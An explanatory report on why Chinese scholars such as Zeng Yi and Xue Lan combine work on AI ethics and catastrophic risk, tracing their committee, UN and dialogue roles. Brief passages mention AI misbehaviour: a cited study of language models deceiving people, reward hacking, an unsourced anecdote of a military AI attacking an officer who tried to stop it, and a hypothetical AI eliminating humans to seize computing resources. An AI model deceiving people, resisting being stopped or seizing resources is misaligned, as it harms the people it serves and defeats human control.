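# Chinese scholars who work on both AI ethics and catastrophic AI risk

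## The question, and the background it needs

Zeng Yi is a professor of artificial intelligence at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He works on both AI ethics and catastrophic AI risk, which researchers in the United States and Britain tend to keep apart. AI ethics deals with fairness, privacy, dignity, responsibility and the other moral questions that AI raises. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of very large or irreversible harm, up to human extinction, from people misusing an AI system or losing the ability to correct or stop it. *Professor Yi Zeng*, published by the British research programme Responsible AI UK, lists him as director of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, a board member of two national committees (one for AI governance, one for AI ethics), and director of a Beijing laboratory for "Safe AI and Superalignment". Superalignment means keeping AI systems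 that are more capable than people in line with human intentions.

In May 2023 Zeng also signed the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted three Chinese experts among the more than 370 people who had signed by then: Zeng, and Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so nobody added Zeng's name without his knowledge.

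A few other Chinese scholars also sit on ethics or governance committees and take part in work on catastrophic risk. Xue Lan, who studies technology policy at Tsinghua, has chaired the expert committee that advises China's science ministry on AI governance, and in October 2023 he co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with some of the world's best-known computer scientists. Such careers may mean that China has no separate ethics and safety camps like those in the United States and Britain, or that so few people are eligible for committee seats that the same names turn up whatever the subject. In the first case, a signature like Zeng's may reflect an ordinary position among Chinese researchers, but in the second it may reflect little beyond the views of the handful of people eligible.

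### The ethics and safety camps in the United States and Britain

In this report, a camp is a group with its own members, venues, priorities and opponents, not just a topic that anyone may take up. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety camp to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI far more capable than people could escape control and destroy humanity. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned that worry into engineering problems such as reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. The ethics camp starts from harm that AI already does, such as biased hiring or unfair credit decisions, and holds that the cause usually lies in society as much as in the code. Faced with the same failure, a safety researcher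 tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher tends to look for an existing inequality that the system has absorbed and spread.

The difference in emphasis reflects a disagreement about facts. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points to the probability of an AI that nobody can control. Safety researchers generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build one, while ethics researchers consider this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Much of the argument about money and urgency follows from this disagreement. The two groups also differ in their values, with the safety agenda leaning towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the ethics agenda towards protecting those who now carry the heaviest burdens.

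The quarrel became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of large language models, responded within days in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They called the feared "powerful digital minds" imaginary and accused the letter's backers of ignoring exploited workers, stolen data and concentrated power. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

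Britain had its own version that autumn, when the government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, including the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, wrote to the prime minister to object. Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* that they complained the summit focused on remote existential risks while people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms, and that it excluded the workers and communities affected.

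Safety researchers complain in turn that ethics researchers dismiss the danger of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments, and often with insults, according to Bristow and colleagues. Many also regard the ethics work of large AI companies as "glorified public relations", as Vox puts it in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*. Roytburg and Miller add that a call for justice or inclusivity may be right but still give an engineer training a model nothing specific to do.

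The two camps also differ in where they publish, how they recruit and who funds them. Ethics researchers have had two main conferences of their own since 2018, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference of their own and rely heavily on preprints and blog posts. In a talk hosted by UC Santa Cruz (2025), Shazeda Ahmed described how overlapping communities built the safety field through career advice, web forums, forecasting and prize competitions. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen names Coefficient Giving, until recently Open Philanthropy, and its network as a central strand of the safety world. Ethics researchers have long complained that money from such funders draws attention away from present harms.

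Membership is the hardest of these marks to measure. Roytburg and Miller tried it with 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to sort papers and authors into safety, ethics or a mixture, then mapped who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between authors in the same category. Yet 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network, about half, had used vocabulary from both safety and ethics. A divided community can evidently contain many people whose topics overlap, which is relevant when looking at Chinese scholars.

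Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how AI ethics and AI safety papers treat each other's field. They had a language model score 3,555 papers on how seriously each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two sets of concerns, and they checked a sample by hand. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Only 32 tried to discredit the other field, and ethics papers did so about four times as often as safety papers. The 95.4% figure is evidence of specialisation more than of hostility, since any narrow technical paper with no reason to mention the other field counts as disengaged. Kasirzadeh works across both fields and signed the 2023 extinction statement while at the University of Edinburgh, so scholars who work on both are not unique to China.

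Dividing researchers into two camps is a simplification. Bristow and colleagues call the binary picture a caricature, and the American argument has since split further. In September 2026, Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* described several factions, including accelerationists who oppose any restraint on AI. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, from AI as Normal Technology, supports far more spending on preparation for pandemics and cyberattacks but rejects the case for AI as an existential risk. Some researchers are trying to close the gap, including through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose conference draws both sides. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) recruited mainly from that conference for *Studying People to Study AI* and still wrote of "two dominant yet divisive camps". Over 90% of the 93 researchers they surveyed were in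 North America or Europe, so their findings cannot establish whether the same division exists in China.

### What 安全 and 伦理 mean

Chinese vocabulary makes the comparison harder. 伦理 (*lunli*) roughly means "ethics", though in China it also names an official field with its own committees and review rules. 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to choose. Chinese leaders have said for years that AI must be 安全、可靠、可控. Translated as "safe, reliable and controllable", the phrase sounds like an instruction to engineers to build systems that will not hurt people or escape human control. "Secure, reliable and controllable" sounds like a warning against depending on foreign technology. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judged from the context that the leaders had meant national security and sovereign control over AI. Both senses can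 also occur in one document. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote a set of 安全 requirements for generative AI in which China's cybersecurity standards committee warns against content that violates "core Socialist values" and also tells companies to be wary of models that can deceive humans or copy themselves. 伦理 can likewise include what Westerners call safety. The *Ethical Norms* for AI that the science ministry's committee issued in 2021 include a demand that AI always stay under human control, which an American reader would consider a safety matter. A job title with either word in it is therefore weak evidence of what its holder works on.

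### Committees, UN bodies and dialogues

Dual-role scholars hold positions in three kinds of body. The first is Chinese ethics and governance committees, which draft principles and advise officials. The most important for this subject are the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, which has worked under the Ministry of Science and Technology since 2019, and the AI ethics subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee.

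United Nations bodies bring together experts from many countries to advise on AI. The Secretary-General created the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of a new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. UNESCO and the World Health Organization have also convened expert groups on AI ethics.

Dialogues on frontier AI safety are unofficial meetings about the safety of the most advanced AI systems. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint statements on extreme risk there since 2023, including one in Beijing in March 2024 on red lines that developers should not cross. The IDAIS signatory pages list Zeng as director of his ethics centre.

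### Three explanations for the overlap

The simplest explanation is that Chinese researchers are not divided into ethics and safety camps. They would then treat bias, privacy and loss of control as parts of one problem, and Zeng would be a prominent example of a common type. If so, scholars without official positions should also move freely between the subjects, and those who work on only one should show little resentment of the other. In Britain, unions and campaign groups could publicly attack their own government's summit, as they did in a 2023 letter. The absence of a similar letter in China might mean that nobody disagrees, or that disagreement there is less visible.

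A second possibility is that appointing bodies treat only a small pool of experts as eligible. Sheehan notes that academics tend to fill Chinese government advisory bodies, while company executives have much less of a voice than in the United States. If candidates must also be senior and comfortable in international meetings, there may be few of them. Two committees that each picked ten people at random from a pool of 30 would share about three members on average, compared with about 0.3 from a pool of 300. On this account, the overlap would appear even if ordinary Chinese researchers had split into camps as firmly as their American colleagues.

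The remaining explanation is convergent selection. Many scholars might be qualified, but the Chinese state and foreign hosts could still choose the same representatives. A ministry has reason to appoint people it trusts. A UN office or Western organiser who wants a Chinese participant with influence at home has reason to look for somebody who already holds an official position, and each invitation makes the next one easier to justify. Convergent selection would mean that the selectors are passing over available alternatives to Zeng and Xue, whereas a small pool would mean that such alternatives are scarce.

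These explanations can each be partly true, and all of them predict the same short list of names at the top. They make different predictions about whether the Chinese researchers who hold no seat also work on both subjects, and whether any of them could have taken the places that Zeng and Xue fill.

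## Which bodies there are and who fills the seats

The ministry governance committee, which Xue Lan chairs, is the best-documented of the Chinese committees. The Ministry of Science and Technology set it up in March 2019 to research policy recommendations on AI and find areas for international cooperation. New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of the committee's first published principles, lists seven members as of 17 June that year. Five came from universities and research institutes: Xue of Tsinghua, Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Gao Qiqi of East China University of Political Science and Law, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two were Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of Megvii, which makes facial-recognition software.

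The investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee, who had no seat, reportedly sent the committee written recommendations for its first meeting. Xue was still the committee's director in July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), but the list of seven gives the ministry's first choices, from 2019, and the other members may have changed since.

This committee's English name varies, so it is easy to count twice when comparing biographies. The Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Lan Xue* lists Xue as director of the "National Expert Committee on Next Generation AI governance", while Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026) lists him as chair of the "National Expert Committee on AI Governance". Zeng's version is the "National Governance Committee of Next Generation Artificial Intelligence". All three translate 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, the name in *薛 澜*, Xue's Chinese biography from Schwarzman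 College, the Tsinghua college where he is dean.

Most of the evidence about the other expert groups comes from Zeng himself. His page on the BrainCog website has twenty entries for advisory posts, one of them a repeat. They include a World Health Organization group on AI in health (from 2019), two UNESCO groups on AI ethics (from 2020 and 2022), the AI committee of China's national science and technology ethics committee (from 2020) and the UN advisory body. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), his participant page for an AI conference in Singapore, also lists the WHO, UN advisory body and first UNESCO posts. This is only modest corroboration, since conference participants often supply their own biographies. Many of the BrainCog entries give a starting year but no end year, so they are better evidence that Zeng joined a body than that he still belongs to it.

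In the table below, "unchecked" means that nobody has yet compared the entry with the body's own records. The body may have other Chinese members.

| Body | Date | Appointing authority | Selection procedure | Chinese members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry governance committee | March 2019 | Ministry of Science and Technology | Ministry names the members; criteria unchecked | Xue Lan (chair), Li Renhan, Huang Tiejun, Gao Qiqi, Zeng Yi, Zhou Bowen, Yin Qi (June 2019) |
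| National AI ethics sub-committee | Zeng a member from 2020 | Unchecked | Unchecked | Zeng Yi (his own list); others unchecked |
| UNESCO expert group on AI ethics | Zeng a member from 2020 | UNESCO | Unchecked | Zeng Yi (his own list); others unchecked |
| WHO expert group on AI in health | Zeng a member from 2019 | WHO | Unchecked | Zeng Yi (his own list); others unchecked |
| UN advisory body | October 2023 | UN Secretary-General | Unchecked | Zeng Yi (his own list); others unchecked |
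| International AI Safety Report's advisers | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| IDAIS | From 2023 | Meeting organisers | Invitation, then a choice to sign | Zeng Yi; others unchecked |
| World Internet Conference's AI committee | November 2024 | World Internet Conference | First meeting adopted a list of candidates | Wang Jian (chief chair), Zeng Yi (co-chair, his own list); others unchecked |
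| UN scientific panel | February 2026 | UN General Assembly | Candidacy, review, Secretary-General's list, vote | Song Haitao, Wang Jian |

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review of the risks of advanced AI. The World Internet Conference, an organisation that holds its main gathering in Wuzhen, China, is in the table because Zeng and one of China's two members of the new UN panel sit on its AI committee.

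### How the ministry appoints its advisers

The governance committee grew out of a national AI development plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2017. At a science ministry meeting to launch the plan that November, the minister-designate, Wang Zhigang, announced the 27-member New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee, which predated the governance committee. The meeting also set up an office of representatives from 15 ministries and commissions to promote the plan, according to Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*.

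Sixteen months later, the ministry founded the governance committee. In May 2019, Wang, by then the minister, said that the committee was drafting principles, which it published in June. That October, vice-minister Li Meng told a conference in Beijing that the ministry had been speeding up the 2017 plan, and counted founding the committee and publishing its principles among the steps taken. He added that the principles expressed China's basic attitude to developing AI responsibly (Huanqiu, *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿*, 2019). The ministry had thus chosen the committee's members, received their advice and cited the resulting principles as evidence of its own policy.

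Murphy's and New America's accounts both begin after the ministry had chosen the members. Neither describes an open call for candidates, a shortlist or a vote, so the ministry's criteria have to be guessed from the people it picked. Its choices for the 2017 committee strongly suggest that it favored senior researchers. The head, Pan Yunhe, and 16 other members belonged to China's national academies of sciences or engineering, whose members are among the country's most senior researchers. Five more came from industry, three were researchers, and only two, including Xue, were professors without academy membership.

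Xue was also the only one of the 27 to sit on the seven-member governance committee. The two committees' 34 seats went to 33 people, so the ministry had no shortage of AI experts to appoint. This is weaker evidence about the supply of governance experts, because the earlier committee advised on AI development and industry, and many of its engineers may have had little interest in writing principles on fairness or privacy.

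Both Xue and Zeng had links to the ministry before it gave them seats on the governance committee. Xue had been on the 2017 committee, and Zeng lists himself as an invited expert at the ministry's research centre for AI development from 2018. The ministry may have chosen them because it already knew them. It is equally possible that there were few specialists on AI governance to choose from, whom the ministry would presumably have met already.

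Being on such a committee may also involve very little work, so a long list of seats can make someone look more influential than they are. Other than the launch, the only event Murphy found in Chinese press reports that the whole 2017 committee attended was a conference in February 2019.

### How the United Nations chose its 2026 panel

The UN scientific panel is the best-documented case because much of its selection was public. In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that provided for the panel (Shanghai Jiao Tong University, *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List*, 2026). The General Assembly established the panel by resolution in 2025.

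The International Telecommunication Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres called the review independent, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). He recommended 40 people, at most about one candidate in 65. Fudan University's *UN Unveils 40 Candidates for the International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) named the two Chinese nominees on 7 February, five days before the Assembly voted.

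*General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, describes the vote on 12 February. The United States objected to the panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate and asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Mexico's representative regretted that anybody had called a vote "on the list as a whole". The Assembly appointed the same 40 people Guterres had recommended, so the individuals were chosen earlier, in the review and in the Secretary-General's office. The members serve in a personal capacity until 11 February 2029.

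Governments may have had a part in the process even though members serve in a personal capacity. Ukraine's representative had "serious reservations" about an expert who, he said, had close links with Russian state institutions and whom Russia had nominated. If he was right, at least one government put forward a candidate. The accounts by Xinhua and UNRIC do not cover who nominated the Chinese members, or whether Zeng or Xue was among the 2,600 candidates, so it is unclear whether the UN passed them over.

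China Daily named the two Chinese choices as Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing specialist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Some English-language pages also call Song president or dean of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The Fudan page lists him only as president of the Shanghai institute, which is probably the safer description. Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and directs Zhejiang Lab. Unlike Zeng's titles, theirs don't point to ethics or catastrophic risk.

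After the vote, China's representative urged the panel to make capacity-building (help for countries with less AI expertise) a "core issue". A cloud-computing engineer and the head of an AI institute would suit that priority well. It is unclear whether Beijing's priorities influenced the choice, since the Secretary-General made the recommendation and also had to balance regions, disciplines and gender.

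### How dialogue organisers invite people

Dialogues on frontier AI safety have no equivalent of the Assembly vote. The organisers of an IDAIS meeting choose whom to invite, the guests decide whether to come, and those who attend decide whether to sign the statement. If a scholar's name is missing from the list of signatories, readers therefore can't tell from the list whether that person was never invited, declined to attend or refused to sign.

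The organisers may value guests who hold official positions, and the way hosts introduce Zeng is consistent with this. The Singapore conference's page lists him first as a professor and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, then as a member of the ministry committee, the UN advisory body and the UNESCO and WHO groups. Earlier appointments evidently help other participants understand who he is. The list is weaker evidence that hosts invited him because of those appointments, since they would list the same posts for someone chosen for his research.

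The World Internet Conference runs a programme on AI safety and governance that brings ethicists and safety researchers together. China Daily (2025) listed Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as its co-leads. Ó hÉigeartaigh was the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and co-directs a China-UK centre on AI ethics and governance, so his titles, like Zeng's, cover both subjects.

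The World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) also includes the philosopher of technology Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Qiao Yu, a leading scientist at Shanghai AI Lab. Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Helen Meng of the Chinese University of Hong Kong are on it too, as are European ethics and law professors and companies such as Alibaba and Ant Group. A Chinese host could therefore find several people besides Zeng and Xue for a programme on both safety and governance. But most of them may have worked on only one of the two, and being listed together doesn't show that they have written anything together.

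### The same people under different kinds of body

The next table sorts nine people by the three kinds of body. They are the seven original members of the ministry committee and the two Chinese members of the UN scientific panel. The last column counts only confirmed seats or signatures.

| Person | Chinese committee | UN body | Frontier safety dialogue | Kinds confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Ministry committee; national AI ethics sub-committee | UN advisory body; UNESCO and WHO groups | IDAIS | 3 |
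| Xue Lan | Ministry committee (chair) | Public administration committee; Internet Governance Forum panel | Unchecked | 2 |
| Song Haitao | Unchecked | UN scientific panel | Unchecked | 1 |
| Wang Jian | Unchecked | UN scientific panel | Unchecked | 1 |
| Li Renhan | Ministry committee | Unchecked | Unchecked | 1 |
| Huang Tiejun | Ministry committee | Unchecked | Unchecked | 1 |
| Gao Qiqi | Ministry committee | Unchecked | Unchecked | 1 |
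| Zhou Bowen | Ministry committee | Unchecked | Unchecked | 1 |
| Yin Qi | Ministry committee | Unchecked | Unchecked | 1 |

Zeng appears under all three kinds of body, Xue under two, and seven others under one each. Further checking could raise any of these counts except Zeng's. Xue would also reach three if he has signed an IDAIS statement. Xue's 2023 paper on extreme AI risks does not count as a seat in a dialogue.

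Xue's score of two also depends on what counts as a UN body. He has belonged to the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration and to the first leadership panel of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN forum on internet policy. Neither is an AI ethics body, so his score falls to one if only UN bodies devoted to AI count. Wang's score could rise to two if the World Internet Conference's AI committee, whose membership is partly international, counts as a Chinese governance committee. Zeng's score stays at three in every case.

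Zeng and Xue reached their positions by different routes. Zeng's posts are nearly all in AI, and many have "ethics" in the title. Xue is a scholar of public policy whose posts include State Council counsellor, an advisory role to China's cabinet, and a seat on a science and technology advisory board at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. On the 2017 committee, he was one of two professors among academicians and executives. An appointing body would have had little reason to choose Xue as an AI researcher interested in ethics, or Zeng as an expert on government.

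The table starts from bodies where at least one of these scholars was already likely to appear, which exaggerates how much they stand out. A table that started from people who have written Chinese papers on AI safety might look quite different.

### Signs of change

The UN scientific panel is the clearest recent case of a UN body choosing Chinese experts other than Zeng and Xue. Zeng was a member of the earlier advisory body, but the two Chinese places on the 2026 panel went to Song and Wang. Wang, at least, had already worked with Zeng on the World Internet Conference's AI committee, which first met in November 2024 with more than 170 members (China Daily, 2024). Wang presided over its plenary a year later as chief chair (China Daily, 2025), and Zeng lists himself as a co-chair on his own page.

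The committee also has more than 170 members, so this connection alone is weak evidence. Wang's prominence in Chinese technology could explain both of his positions without any help from Zeng or the conference.

Zeng was one of the people who briefed the UN Security Council in July 2023 at its first formal meeting on AI, which the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* summarises. Before the Council's planned discussion of AI and international security on 23 September 2026, the Chinese guests named in news reports were companies. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*, a Reuters story, reported that DeepSeek would brief the Council, citing two sources. One of them said that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese AI developer, had been invited to make statements, that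 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not plan to attend, and that plans could still change.

Before the meeting, Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, repeated the Reuters report and said representatives of both companies were "expected to brief" the Council. Chinese experts told the newspaper that this reflected the growing role of Chinese firms in global discussions of AI. Global Times also mistakenly said the meeting was the second time that AI had been formally on the Council's agenda. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* mentions another meeting on AI in 2024, chaired by Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state.

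Reports from the day name no Chinese company among the speakers. Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) lists four invited speakers: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN scientific panel; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's longer English account, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), lists the same four. Arab News names the same three company executives.

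DeepSeek and Moonshot almost certainly did not brief the Council, whatever invitations they had received, and the reports don't explain why. A news report can leave out a minor speaker, but China's state agency would have had every reason to mention a briefing by either company.

China's speaker was its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong. According to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express, he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI, and for equal attention to development and security. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, because comparable American tools had more restrictions. No Chinese researcher or executive was among the invited speakers, and Bengio was the scientist who spoke about loss of control.

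Inviting companies instead of scholars would also change what the Council hears. Reuters noted that the heads of China's leading AI developers have rarely said in public that AI systems could deceive people, evade control or cause catastrophic harm, and that they stayed largely silent as the debate grew in September 2026. An executive from DeepSeek might therefore not have given the Council a second Chinese voice on catastrophic risk.

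## Zeng Yi: ethics director and extinction-risk signatory

Zeng warned the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction, and he published the speech under his title as director of an AI ethics centre. Before he worked on ethics or safety, he studied computer science in Beijing and then set out to build machines modelled on the human brain.

### From brain-inspired AI to superalignment

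Zeng traces his choice of career to Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, which the professor of his introductory AI course screened for the class. In the film, two researchers discuss simulating a human brain to build a robot that could love. Zeng told TIME (2023) that he wanted from then on to "build a robot that can love the human species". At the Chinese Academy of Sciences he has worked on brain-inspired intelligence, AI systems designed to resemble human brains as closely as possible, in the hope that they would have a sense of morality.

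By the late 2010s he was also running an ethics centre. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank where he was a fellow from 2018 to 2020, lists him as deputy director of the Academy's Research Center for Brain-inspired Intelligence and director of the Research Center on AI Ethics and Governance at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a separate institute. GESDA, a Swiss foundation for science diplomacy, calls the ethics centre the "Research Center on AI Ethics and Safety", and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence calls it "AI Ethics and Sustainable Development". These are probably three names for one centre, so the name is weak evidence of what its staff studied. The Cambridge page also lists Zeng as a chief scientist at Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, where Xue Lan is dean, so the two men have belonged to the same institute as well as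 the same committee.

Zeng's better-known ethics post is director of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance at the Institute of Automation, the part of the Academy where he has spent his career. He has also co-directed a China-UK centre for AI ethics and governance there, probably the one that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-directs from Cambridge.

Zeng's own list of positions on BrainCog includes a seat from 2018 to 2021 on the advisory board of a Cambridge project, Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of task. He took the seat a year before he joined the ministry committee, so his interest in catastrophic risk did not begin with official ethics work. The advisory seat doesn't show that he was doing research on such risks at the time.

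He later founded three bodies with safety or the long term in their names. The Center for Long-term AI is probably the oldest, because a profile of Zeng from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists it but not the other two. That profile dates from October 2023 or later, since it also mentions the UN advisory body. By April 2025, SCAI listed him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) and founding director of the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. Public money supports at least some of this work, since his group's main paper on superalignment acknowledges a grant from Beijing's major science and technology programme.

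Zeng may have recently left the Academy or added a post elsewhere. In February 2026 China Daily still described him as a researcher at the Academy's Institute of Automation. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which he co-led and which came out in November 2026, lists him under Beijing-AISI and the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence at Renmin University but does not mention the Academy.

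### The signatures, the Security Council and the Sanders panel

Zeng signed the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023. In 2025 he joined a more demanding call to ban the development of superintelligence until it is safe. Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses people in every respect. Open letters include few of their signatories' reasons, so Zeng's are easier to find in his speeches and papers.

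The UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), the official record of Zeng's briefing on 18 July 2023, shows that the Council's president invited him and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, under rule 39. The Council uses that rule to hear people with relevant expertise, so Zeng did not speak as China's representative.

Most of the speech was about war and peace, with one paragraph on extinction, according to the text in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). Zeng wanted people to keep "sufficient, effective and responsible" control of every weapon that uses AI. He warned about cognitive overload, where an operator has formal control but too much information to exercise it. He asked governments to stop AI-enabled weapons from spreading, to keep humans responsible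 for final decisions on nuclear weapons, and to use AI to identify disinformation and defend networks. He also suggested a Security Council working group on AI, because experts would find it easier than governments to agree.

Extinction was the main subject when Zeng next appeared before foreign politicians. On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk from AI, livestreamed from the Capitol. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) put its length at roughly 75 minutes. Zeng and Xue joined online at 7 a.m. Beijing time. The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal.

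Sanders asked whether Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner, was exaggerating when he gave AI a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. Zeng agreed that the threat was real but gave no estimate of his own. He also brought up rules that ten Chinese ministries had recently issued on AI services that imitate people, including restrictions on close, human-like interaction with children. Zeng raised this at a meeting about extinction, though in the United States protecting children from chatbots would usually count as an ethics issue.

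American critics attacked the invitation more than anything the two guests said. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen objected to including scientists from China. Sanders replied that if President Trump could meet with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could meet too. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, which has the full transcript, also quotes a Washington Post editorial that called his approach to AI cooperation a dangerous fantasy. None of these objections concerns whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

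Zeng has been able to make his case in the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), which interviewed him about superintelligence in February. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts in English. He said it was better to slow down a little and lay a solid foundation for safety than to seek quick success.

State media were much harsher when American executives called for a slowdown that September. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a China Daily editorial that called the executives' proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and a Global Times attack on a "Cold War playbook". Those editorials object mainly to American companies writing the rules without China, which is compatible with Zeng's support for global cooperation led by the UN.

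Zeng seems to take the risk of extinction more seriously than the Chinese government does. CNA reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain. Brian Tse, whose company Concordia AI works on AI safety and governance in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. If Tse is right, Zeng is less unusual among Chinese experts than among officials, though Tse's work probably puts him in contact with the experts who worry most.

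### Why he thinks superintelligence is dangerous

Zeng told the Security Council that current AI systems, including generative ones, are information-processing tools that only seem intelligent, and that they cannot be "trusted as responsible agents" because they lack real understanding. He therefore argued that a system that doesn't understand death should not decide to kill anyone, and that governments should not hand foreign negotiations to AI. He also objected to chatbots that write "I think", since there is no "I" in the model.

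"Real understanding" is hard to test, and some of the evidence that Zeng and his colleagues cite fits badly with the claim that machines lack it. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which language models could understand and induce false beliefs in others and carry out deceptive strategies. Zeng could answer that this is clever processing without understanding, but people would need protection from a deceptive system either way, so the distinction adds little to the argument for safety. Also, if a system without understanding made fewer fatal mistakes than a tired officer, its lack of understanding would not be an obvious reason to exclude it. Zeng's conclusion about weapons is easier to defend on the ground that nobody can hold a machine to account.

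Zeng told the Council that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so might take decades. This doesn't show that a superintelligence would do harm, because it could lack a reason to protect people without having a reason to hurt them.

Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* (2025), a summary of his lecture at Peking University, gives this example: if people told an AI to complete a huge calculation at any cost, it might eliminate humans in order to monopolise the computers. The danger comes from competition for resources and doesn't require the AI to be hostile. A critic can object that the example depends on a foolish instruction and a system that takes it literally, while today's language models are often good at inferring what people mean. The objection is weaker for a system that understands the intention but doesn't share it,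 which is the case that worries Zeng. In the same lecture, he told students that a military AI had tried to attack an officer who was stopping its mission. Yenching Academy's account doesn't give the country, the date or the system's name, so the story adds nothing to the argument.

Zeng often says that a superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants. He argues that people who are unkind to weaker creatures have no good answer when asked why a stronger one should be kind to them. This is an effective moral challenge but a doubtful prediction. An AI's motives depend on how developers train it, so however people treat ants, a well-designed system could be kind to humans and a badly designed one could be dangerous. The comparison supports a prediction only if AI learns its values from human conduct, which Zeng believes it does.

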